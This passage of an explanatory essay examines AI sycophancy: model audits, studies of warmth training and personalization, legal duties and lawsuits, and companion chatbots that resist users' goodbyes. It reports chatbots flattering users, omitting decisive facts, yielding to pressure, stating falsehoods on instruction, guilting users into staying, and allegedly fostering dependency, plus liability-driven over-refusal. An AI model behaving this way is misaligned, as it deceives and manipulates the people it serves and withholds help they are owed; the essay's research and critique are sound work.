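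Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models, but it was also less warm, less fun and more discouraging than its predecessor, Mythos 5. If users react as they did to GPT‑5, Anthropic may face pressure to reverse some of these changes. The company treats coldness and moralising as faults, so it is not simply making its models as critical as possible.

The audit also scores the omission of important facts separately from sycophancy, and Mythos 5.1 scored broadly similarly to other recent models on omission. An assistant could therefore improve its sycophancy score by praising the candle seller less, while still leaving out important facts such as the rent.

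The judge in this audit was Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, which could share some blind spots with the model it was judging. A test run jointly with a rival would be more convincing. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The judge scores every transcript for almost every behaviour, even if the subject gives little opportunity for it, so an average is a poor measure of how often real users encounter flattery. The company also acknowledges that its coverage of very long exchanges is limited.

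The same document also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to say something it knew to be false, as long as it judged the harm to be low. Flattery often looks like a low-harm falsehood, so a model that is fairly candid by default might still flatter people in an app built by another business, if the developer asks it to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports on the related problem of emotional reliance among users under 18. GPT‑6 Astra followed the company's standards for teenagers better than GPT‑5.6 Sol did in difficult cases based on real conversations. OpenAI cautions that these results do not show how often problems arise in ordinary use. The test also does not measure sycophancy, since an assistant can discourage dependence and still agree too readily. But the test is progress, because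 in April 2025 OpenAI's work on emotional reliance was not part of its launch process.

OpenAI also found Astra less likely to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. So both companies are trying to avoid lecturing users as well as flattering or entangling them, which one would expect if users dislike both extremes.

### A race, a stable level or a decline?

The evidence from 2024 to early 2026 best fits a stable level of flattery in everyday advice from general-purpose assistants. Flattery could have risen slowly, but there was no rapid race to increase it, unless that race happened in something the survey did not measure.

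The declines that Anthropic reports do not contradict this. One company's improvement may not show up in an average across eight companies, particularly if another's models are getting worse, and Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out after the survey. Open praise and automatic agreement have plausibly declined at companies that now test for them, but so far the evidence comes mostly from those companies.

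No study has repeated the same test of personal advice across several years of products, with memory switched on and conversations of realistic length. No comparable record exists for companion chatbots or for what assistants leave out. These cases matter most because they are where users find flattery hardest to notice or seem to like it most, so a stable average on questions about money and effort is only limited reassurance.

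The effect of competition is even harder to determine. The companies competed throughout this period, so there is no period of weaker competition to compare it with. Public criticism, lawsuits and the companies' own principles could also have reduced flattery, hiding any increase caused by competition.

Data on how many users leave would help more than another ranking of models. If many subscribers moved to a more flattering rival after GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o, that would strongly support the critics' claim that candour loses customers. If most complained but stayed, OpenAI had more freedom to offer a less flattering model than it seemed to think. OpenAI can probably tell from its records which happened, but outsiders know only that people complained and that the company brought GPT‑4o back.

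## Can users choose a style without choosing how honest the assistant is?

The case for pluralism assumes that a warm assistant gives the same advice as a blunt one. The warm and blunt replies to the candle seller show that this is possible in a single answer. It may be harder across a whole model, because training that changes a model's tone can also change other behavior. If making a model warmer also makes it agree with users more, people who choose a friendlier tone will get less accurate answers, probably without knowing it.

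### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT‑4o. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated and had GPT‑4o rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning. They trained each model on the warmer replies, then compared it with the original on questions with right answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

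The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
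| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably describes the worse cases, since the average for a plain question is lower. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language page of the same title (2026), most models will answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

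The researchers also checked other explanations for the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra training did not by itself cause the errors in the warm versions of those models.

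Telling models to be warm in a system prompt, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent costs.

### Is warmth to blame?

The cold replies were also rewritten, so this check lacks the simplest comparison, training on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a similar dataset of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on the original replies and, separately, on warm versions. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

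| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training for warmth did no more damage here than training on the same conversations in their original tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long, casual chats and short factual questions.

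Both findings could be right if small models lose accuracy from almost any extra training, while larger ones lose it mainly from being trained to be warm. All three models were about the size of the smallest one in the Oxford experiments, which was also the one that lost general knowledge. Training a large model on the original replies would help test this explanation.

Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for attempts to win the model's agreement. Factual accuracy changed much less than with the larger set.

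Honesty still suffered. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. Varying the tone gave a better score than uniform warmth every time, but two of the models still scored lower than before training. Some of that loss may again come from the training itself, because this experiment had no version trained with an unchanged tone. Even so, the result suggests that the paper's title understates the harm from warmth.

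Varying the tone also fell far short of eliminating sycophancy. In a separate test, the model that improved most gave the non-sycophantic answer 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

### Settling the answer before the tone

A more promising method is to let the model reach its judgement first and adjust the wording afterwards. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tried this with Reddit quarrels in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They wanted replies to be more receptive, which means showing an understanding of the other person's view even while disagreeing with it.

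Each model judged the same quarrel twice, once as the poster told it and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the verdict did not depend on who told the story, and a higher score means the model went easier on the poster.

| | Ordinary reply | Told to be more receptive | Answered first, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

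Asking for receptive replies shifted the verdicts toward the user. Rewording finished answers made them much more receptive but hardly changed their verdicts.

People also preferred the more receptive replies. Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants pairs of replies that both told the poster he or she was in the wrong, whereas the experiments described earlier, in which people preferred flattering replies to critical ones, changed the verdict as well as the wording. Participants rated the more receptive version of a human comment 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the gain was only 0.13 for replies written by a model, which were already fairly tactful. The participants were judging other people's quarrels, though, and someone who has just learned that she is in the wrong may like a tactful reply less.

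The same work exposes a problem with some tests of social sycophancy. When the researchers made human comments more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the comments scored as more sycophantic on measures that include parts of ELEPHANT. A company that trained its assistant to do well on such measures could remove tact along with flattery.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring sycophancy and coldness separately. A simulated user presses an assistant over five messages, and a judge model reads the whole conversation. The eight current models tested failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios. Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply, so the survey of 54 models could not have detected them.

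The researchers then changed the system prompt. One prompt told the model to put accuracy first, and another asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth together.

| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT‑6 Astra, sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
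| GPT‑6 Astra, cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

"Cold" replies here are those that ignore or distort what the user has shared, or override her choices. The combined prompt lost some of the gain in honesty but avoided the coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. Still, honesty and warmth look partly separable in current models if someone aims for both.

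### When the assistant knows who is asking

Assistants also adapt to what they know about a user, whether or not she has chosen a style. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) studied this with nine models and five datasets covering personal advice, Reddit quarrels, debates, conflicts between a long-term goal and an immediate wish, and factual questions.

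For the advice, quarrels and debates, each model responded with and without a randomly chosen profile of an invented user, which gave details such as age, education and personality. Another model compared the two responses. The figures below show how often the response written with the profile had more of each quality, so 50% means the profile made no difference.

| | More validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's view |
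|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Reddit quarrels | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debates | not reported | not reported | 70% |

In the first two rows, the last column measures whether the model accepted the user's framing of the problem. For debates, it measures openness to the user's position. With a profile, the models gave gentler advice but were also more likely to question the user's framing, while in debates they were more open to the user's position. On factual questions, the profile made no systematic difference.

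Kelley and Riedl think the role explains this, because an adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, whereas a debating partner treats them as a reason to avoid conflict. They did not test that mechanism directly, and the advice result may have a simpler explanation. Without a profile, the model received only a question, which gave it little to challenge. In the Reddit quarrels, it also received a description of the situation, and the profile made no difference to framing.

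The results were more worrying in longer arguments. Over ten rounds, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a profile alone. The same happened when the model was defending someone's long-term goal against what she wanted now. The candle seller might therefore sway the model more by describing how much the business means to her than by producing better sales figures.

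In debates, the models also conceded more to users whose profiles suggested they liked validation. Someone could therefore get a more flattering assistant without changing a setting. However, the study used only simulated users, and real users may reveal their preferences more gradually.

### What users can change

ChatGPT's controls cover style more than candour. Users can choose one of the eight personalities, and since December 2025 they have also been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says these keep the same capabilities "but adjust the vibe." None of the four newer controls sets how readily ChatGPT disagrees.

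The settings do change ChatGPT's tone. A TechRadar reviewer found in *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that they took effect at once and could make ChatGPT sound like a human resources representative or an overdramatic friend. According to another OpenAI help page, a chosen style does not carry over into computer code, and saved memories or custom instructions can override it. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, the columnist Komando (2026) estimates that most people have never opened these settings, which is believable.

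People who want less flattery often try writing their own prompts. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on about 144,000 Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025. By a rough keyword count, 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. Some users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning or asked what they were overlooking. One found that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than those beginning with "You are."

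Other users tried to hide what they wanted to hear. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, instead of saying you felt unwell after eating one and asking whether they are an allergen. The general question avoids hinting at an answer but leaves out a symptom, so the more neutral answer may be less useful.

When such tricks failed, some people skimmed past the compliments or moved to another assistant, such as Grok. Others stopped having personal conversations with AI, some because they felt that customising the model had made it less intelligent. These users had noticed the flattery, but people who take it at face value have no reason to look for a workaround.

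### Those who would not choose candour

Critics of free choice argue that the people who most need candour are the least likely to choose it. This has some support in the Reddit discussions, where people who valued ChatGPT's affirmation were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and other users said isolated people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to become dependent on it.

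But some vulnerable people know what they need. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT fed the anxiety by supplying illness statistics on request. This person wanted ChatGPT to resist such requests, though not at the moment of making them. A setting chosen on a calm day could help in such cases, if the assistant kept to it when the user later pushed back.

Defenders of free choice reply that overriding people's preferences to protect them is paternalistic. The forum's users argued over an article about a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT's support helpful, although it never challenged her. One user replied that the critics knew nothing of her inner life. Other people reported that validation had helped them recognise abuse, and an assistant that kept insisting on the other side's view could have harmed them.

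This reply is persuasive about tone and about who makes the decision, but much weaker as a defence of leaving out facts. The rules that Pulipaka and colleagues use allow an assistant to give firm advice, but not to keep insisting once the user has declined or to make further help conditional on obedience. By that standard, mentioning the rent to the candle seller is not paternalistic, because she can still quit on Friday, but it would be paternalistic to refuse to help with her resignation letter until she changed her mind.

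Someone who asks not to hear bad news is a harder case. A patient may tell her doctor that she does not want to know her odds of survival, and the doctor can reasonably respect that because the patient knows what kind of fact she is declining to hear. But a user who turned up an assistant's warmth last December was not asking it to withhold bad news about her rent.

### A floor of honesty

One way to respect both concerns is to fix a minimum standard of honesty and let users choose any tone above it. At every setting, the assistant would:

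- say nothing that it has good reason to think false;
- mention any fact likely to change the user's decision, unless she has specifically asked not to hear it;
- change its judgement in response to evidence or argument, but not to insistence or a change of tone.

Letting users choose freely gives them more control, but a setting labelled "warmth" could change the advice they get without their knowledge. Giving everyone the same personality avoids that, but it means the assistant treats a grieving person and a programmer in the same manner.

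One way to build such a floor is to have the assistant answer first and reword the answer afterwards. A company could check the floor by asking the assistant the same questions at every setting. If the assistant encouraged 30 out of 100 people in the candle seller's position to quit at its warmest setting and 10 at its bluntest, the floor would have failed. If it encouraged 30 at both, it might still be flattering everyone, so the company should also compare these answers with those it gives when asked about someone else.

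The standard is hardest to apply where no answer is clearly right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that in open-ended advice, the same empathetic wording can be good communication or a way to avoid challenging the user. Even when Reddit's top comment and a model both judged a poster to be in the wrong, participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment disagreed 27% of the time. A floor can therefore require consistent, reasoned advice, but it can't prescribe the verdict in every quarrel.

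Tone can also hide an answer without changing it. Kelley and Riedl warn that readers may mistake empathy and hedging for agreement, even when a careful reading shows otherwise. If a warm reply mentioned the rent among three compliments, the candle seller might miss the important fact. The main objection has to be easy to find at every style setting.

A floor might not cause a company to lose many users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, which is associated with favourable impressions of an assistant, from obsequiousness, which is not, so a company may be able to keep the excitement and drop the obsequiousness. The participants who preferred tactful criticism to blunt criticism also support this. But they were choosing between two honest replies, and a company with a floor would also have to compete with assistants that are just as warm and tell the user she is right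 even when she is wrong.

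## Would a duty of care or loyalty change what companies build?

A company that holds its assistant to a minimum standard of honesty may lose users to rivals that don't, unless the law requires all of them to meet it. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. A duty of loyalty would forbid it to put its own interests above those of the person it serves. People are already suing AI companies for negligence, but the duty of loyalty is still mostly a proposal by scholars.

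### If the candle seller sued

Suppose the candle seller quits her job after the assistant praises her plan, and three months later she owes $4,500 in rent. The company had found that users are more likely to renew their subscriptions when the assistant praises their plans, so it kept the praise.

To win a duty-of-care claim, she would have to show that the company owed her a duty, that a reasonable company would have done more to prevent such advice, and that the company's failure to do so caused her loss. The company would answer that she had already decided to quit before she asked. American courts also often refuse to award compensation when carelessness causes only financial loss, so she might lose even with good evidence.

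To win on loyalty, she would have to show that the company had become a fiduciary, as a lawyer or trustee is, and that its wish for renewals shaped the advice. Courts often make a fiduciary with a conflict of interest justify its conduct, and they can take away its profit even if the client lost nothing. To be compensated for the unpaid rent, she would still have to connect it to the disloyalty.

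| | Duty of care | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Take reasonable precautions, such as testing for sycophancy | Keep its interest in renewals from shaping advice at her expense |
| What she must prove | Carelessness that caused her loss | A fiduciary role, and a conflict that influenced the design |
| Flattery that arose by accident | Can be a breach | Usually not a breach |
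| Flattery for profit that did no harm | Gives her no claim | Can still be a breach |

OpenAI says the flattery in its April 2025 update was accidental, which would make it a question of the duty of care. It would also have been a question of the duty of loyalty if staff had known that users' clicks rewarded flattery and had kept training on them to protect renewals.

### From personal data to advice

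The loyalty proposal began as an answer to a privacy problem. The law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries." According to *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), he wanted the law to impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on them, much as it does on doctors, lawyers and accountants. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the loyalty part, proposing that companies should not process data or design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Including design matters here because an assistant can flatter people without misusing their data.

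Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea to AI assistants. He points out that developers control things that matter a great deal to users, that users can't check how developers use this control, and that users come to rely on an assistant as they tell it more about themselves. These facts alone don't create a fiduciary relationship. Lange thinks the developer creates one by undertaking to act for the user, which it does by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for her interests, and so inviting her to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them.

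This is probably the easiest step to dispute. A shop assistant can also be attentive and concerned, but people don't regard him as a trustee. Lange's case is stronger for an assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details, and he argues that even a general-purpose assistant used this way would qualify. But a company might then limit its duties by giving the assistant less memory or a colder manner, which some users would regret.

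### Separating engagement from design

In Lange's account, whether a company is loyal to its users depends on what it measures. Measuring real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, not loyalty. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start, since the company is using its own interest to decide how the assistant treats people.

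On this view, a company can breach its duty without harming anyone. Lange compares such a company to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she personally profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of that interest.

Fiduciary law deals with conflicts in a fixed order. The fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that it no longer affects its judgement, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the activity. Lange proposes four ways to neutralise the conflict over engagement:

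- separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training, evaluation and the assistant's behaviour;
- have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests, and make the company justify any choice that favours engagement;
- record the reasons for decisions that affect users, so that outsiders can examine them later;
- make identifiable people responsible for those decisions.

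In a hypothetical case, a company has two versions of its assistant. Out of 100 subscribers, 96 would renew with the first and 90 with the second. When people describe risky plans, the first mentions the main risk 60% of the time and the second 95%. Under Lange's scheme, the design team would choose without seeing the renewal figures, and an executive who overruled it would have to record the reason. The second version would be much more likely to reach users than if one team with a growth target saw both sets of figures.

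Separating the design team from renewal figures wouldn't remove flattery that comes from user ratings. A team that trains on thumbs-up clicks can still produce a sycophantic assistant. Lange accepts that sycophancy arises this way whatever a company's business model, and that only better measurement can fix it. He also thinks the conflict is harder to neutralise than in finance, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas an engagement measure can be what a model learns to maximise. If engineers can't separate the measure from the training objective, the company would have to stop optimising the assistant in that way.

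Going without ads, as Anthropic does, eliminates one source of the conflict but leaves the interest in renewals.

### Lawsuits over agreeable chatbots

The private lawsuits rely on older legal ideas. Most combine negligence, or failure to take care, with strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes sycophancy as a recurring theme in claims of defective design. Plaintiffs argue either that a chatbot is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits.

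The best-known ruling concerns Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) reports her reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they could control that risk. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

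At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death. That question will not go to trial in this case because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). The terms are largely undisclosed.

A larger group of suits concerns ChatGPT. The petition to coordinate them alleges that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through features including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms and constant availability. In February 2026, a judge granted the petition and coordinated 12 cases, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He also paused arguments over whether the claims were legally sound until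 a judge was assigned to the whole group.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14, 2026, which they expect to join the existing group of cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026) says two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, developed psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Another suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who took his own life after conversations that allegedly persuaded him that life was suffering. If that is what happened, the chatbot led him to a belief instead of agreeing with one he already held, and a less sycophantic model might not have helped.

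These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that its product causes such deaths. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if the plaintiffs win, the verdict may leave unclear whether sycophancy alone makes a product defective, because they also blame memory, human-like manners and weak safeguards.

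The suits could still change what companies build. Rinkerman notes that courts have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company knew of a danger and gave no warning, or did not adequately study its product's safety. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a company that left one out now would find that hard to defend. But plaintiffs can also use a test that shows a problem as evidence, which may tempt companies to test as little as they can get away with.

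### What a statute could add

Courts decide these questions slowly, one case at a time. According to Mondaq, they have not yet adopted a general duty for AI companies or a general theory of what makes an AI product defective. Congress could settle both. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. The candle seller would no longer have to argue that an assistant is a product, but she would still have to show that it caused her loss.

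In December 2018, a group of Democrats introduced an earlier Senate bill that drew directly on Balkin's proposal for a fiduciary duty, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, later appeared to endorse the idea (Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*). The bill did not become law. Zuckerberg's apparent support may mean that companies find such a duty acceptable, or that they expect it to change little.

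Another advantage of a statute is that it binds every company at once. In the earlier example with two companies and 100 users, flattery won a company 20 extra users whatever its rival did. If each user brings in $200 of profit a year, flattery is worth $4,000. If losing a lawsuit costs $10,000, flattery is still profitable unless the chance of losing one in a year is above 40%. Above 40%, both companies do better by staying candid, and each keeps its 50 users. Goedecke compares such regulation of AI products to building codes, which stop builders from skipping safety steps to save money.

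A court order, by contrast, binds only the company that was sued. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose daughter died asks for damages and an order compelling OpenAI to add safeguards. If such an order made only ChatGPT more candid, users who wanted flattery could switch to another company's model. Rivals might change too, for fear of being sued next, but the order wouldn't require them to. Even a statute would leave gaps. Lange's duties, for instance, don't necessarily cover models that people download and run themselves.

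### Vague standards and nervous companies

"Reasonable care" and "the user's interests" are vague terms, and it is often unclear what good advice would be, so a company can't know in advance whether a jury will find its assistant too encouraging. But doctors and lawyers work under similarly open standards, and a duty can regulate how a company makes decisions without prescribing the advice. A court could find that the company chose a training method because it raised renewals without deciding whether the candle seller should have quit. Richards and Hartzog would also add specific rules to the general duty. Companies may still respond to procedural requirements by producing paperwork and changing nothing, and Lange warns that they could adopt his measures while leaving the conflict intact.

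A worse problem is that liability could make assistants too cautious. Someone who loses her savings after an assistant encouraged her can sue, but someone whose assistant talked her out of starting a business will probably never find out that it would have succeeded. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore have its assistant hedge, refuse or send people to a professional. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an accuracy-first prompt made models much colder, which suggests this could happen easily.

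Goldman, a law professor, thinks the Garcia ruling is extremely dangerous for the industry. The judge also let claims against Google proceed, partly because Google had allegedly helped integrate its models into Character.AI. Goldman argues that if suppliers can be liable for what other companies build, they may stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would leave users fewer assistants to choose from.

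A duty of loyalty carries less of this risk, because honest advice that turns out badly does not breach it. Lange also guards against paternalism with a separate duty of good faith. Suppose a developer makes an existing assistant push back more because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects engagement to fall. Lange thinks this can wrong users who had settled into working with the old version, even if the developer is right about what is good for them. He would have the company justify the change and consider making it optional. This would constrain companies that want to reduce flattery, though presumably they could still remove flattery they had introduced to serve themselves.

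### Shareholders and free speech

Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to its users when its directors already owe duties to shareholders. In a passage quoted by *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argue that Balkin's model would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting either the duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law. The usual answer is that directors have to pursue profit within the law. Asset managers already owe loyalty to their clients while their directors answer to shareholders, and a statute protecting users would work the same way. The objection is weaker still for OpenAI and Anthropic because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' profits.

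Khan and Pozen's other objection is more persuasive. They fear that calling companies fiduciaries will encourage "an enervating complacency" about the companies' power and distract from stronger regulation. A company funded by advertising could declare itself loyal, set up a review board and keep selling its users' attention. Lange replies that his duties are meant to complement regulation and competition policy, and he limits them to assistants that people use over long periods. He would also require companies to stop any activity whose conflict of interest can't be neutralised, which, if enforced, would go well beyond a declaration of loyalty.

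In the United States, companies also have a free-speech defence. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful speech, and that users have a right to receive its chatbots' output. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds plenty of precedent for dismissing such suits against media companies. Judge Conway said only that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and Goldman considers it obvious that strings of words are speech.

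Goldman also rejects her distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction is especially hard to apply to sycophancy. A missing age check is separate from what a chatbot says, but when an assistant is too agreeable, the alleged defect is what it says. A rule requiring assistants to disagree more often would therefore be vulnerable in court.

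A rule against training on retention would probably be easier to defend, since it would let the assistant express any opinion and restrict only the company's reasons for shaping it. Balkin's analogy also supports such a rule, because clients can already sue lawyers and doctors over bad advice, even though advice is made of words. Goldman would presumably object that design choices are expression. The question is now before a federal court in Florida, in a suit over a mass shooting at a university. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the plaintiff's argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

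### Harm too small to sue over

The lawsuits concern deaths, psychosis and violence, but most of the harm from flattery is probably much smaller. If it cost each of a million users $20 in bad decisions, the total would be $20 million, yet nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action, in which many people sue together, can solve the problem of legal costs, but it would still be hard to prove that flattery caused the losses, because each user had a different conversation and might have made the same decision anyway. Some effects, such as being slightly less satisfied with one's friends, also have no obvious price.

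Courts are also wary of claims over widely shared harm. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that an appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence claims over children's mental health. The districts sued over harm to their students, so the ruling does not prevent a user from suing over her own injury. But it removes one way to sue over many small harms together.

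Companies facing only injury suits therefore have most reason to fix how their assistants respond to people in crisis, and much less reason to make sure an assistant mentions the candle seller's rent. A duty of loyalty could cover her case because it doesn't depend on proof of harm, especially if a regulator could inspect a company's training records and penalise it for optimising for renewals. Without inspections, the duty would be hard to enforce, since users can't see which measures shaped the advice they received.

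## Can dark-pattern and chatbot laws forbid flattery?

A legislature can ban a practice outright, so that nobody has to prove the small harm done by a single conversation. Lawmakers have already banned some dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not make if they were well informed and unpressured. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. New York has now put flattery on a list of things chatbots may not do with children.

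### When a conversation becomes a dark pattern

A chatbot can steer people through what it mentions, what it leaves out and when it brings things up. Whether a reply is a dark pattern depends on what the user would otherwise have done, which a regulator can't easily determine. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about quitting her job to sell candles, and the reply leaves out the rent she would have to pay. If she would have kept her job after hearing about the rent, the reply steered her. If she would have quit anyway, it only made her feel better about quitting.

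It is easier to tell when someone is trying to leave, because they have said what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when people say goodbye to a companion chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

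The researchers then had GPT‑4o play the user with six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies to the goodbye, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Their tactics included guilt and hints about something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

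De Freitas and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. But the replies alone don't show that anyone designed them for that purpose. Character.ai hosts millions of user-created characters, and a possessive boyfriend character may be clingy because someone wrote him that way. This explanation fits Replika less well, since it gives each user a single companion and its replies pressed users to stay in 31% of cases.

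To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Inclination to stop using the app |
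|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. People were not staying because they enjoyed the conversation, and many were just being polite. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have recorded these extra messages as success.

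Hinting at something more to say was the most effective tactic, yet it made people no more inclined to abandon the app than a neutral goodbye did. It also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Competition might therefore discourage companions from being needy or possessive, but do little to discourage hinting. The researchers paid participants for short sessions and required them to say goodbye, so the results don't show whether people would tire of the hints after a month.

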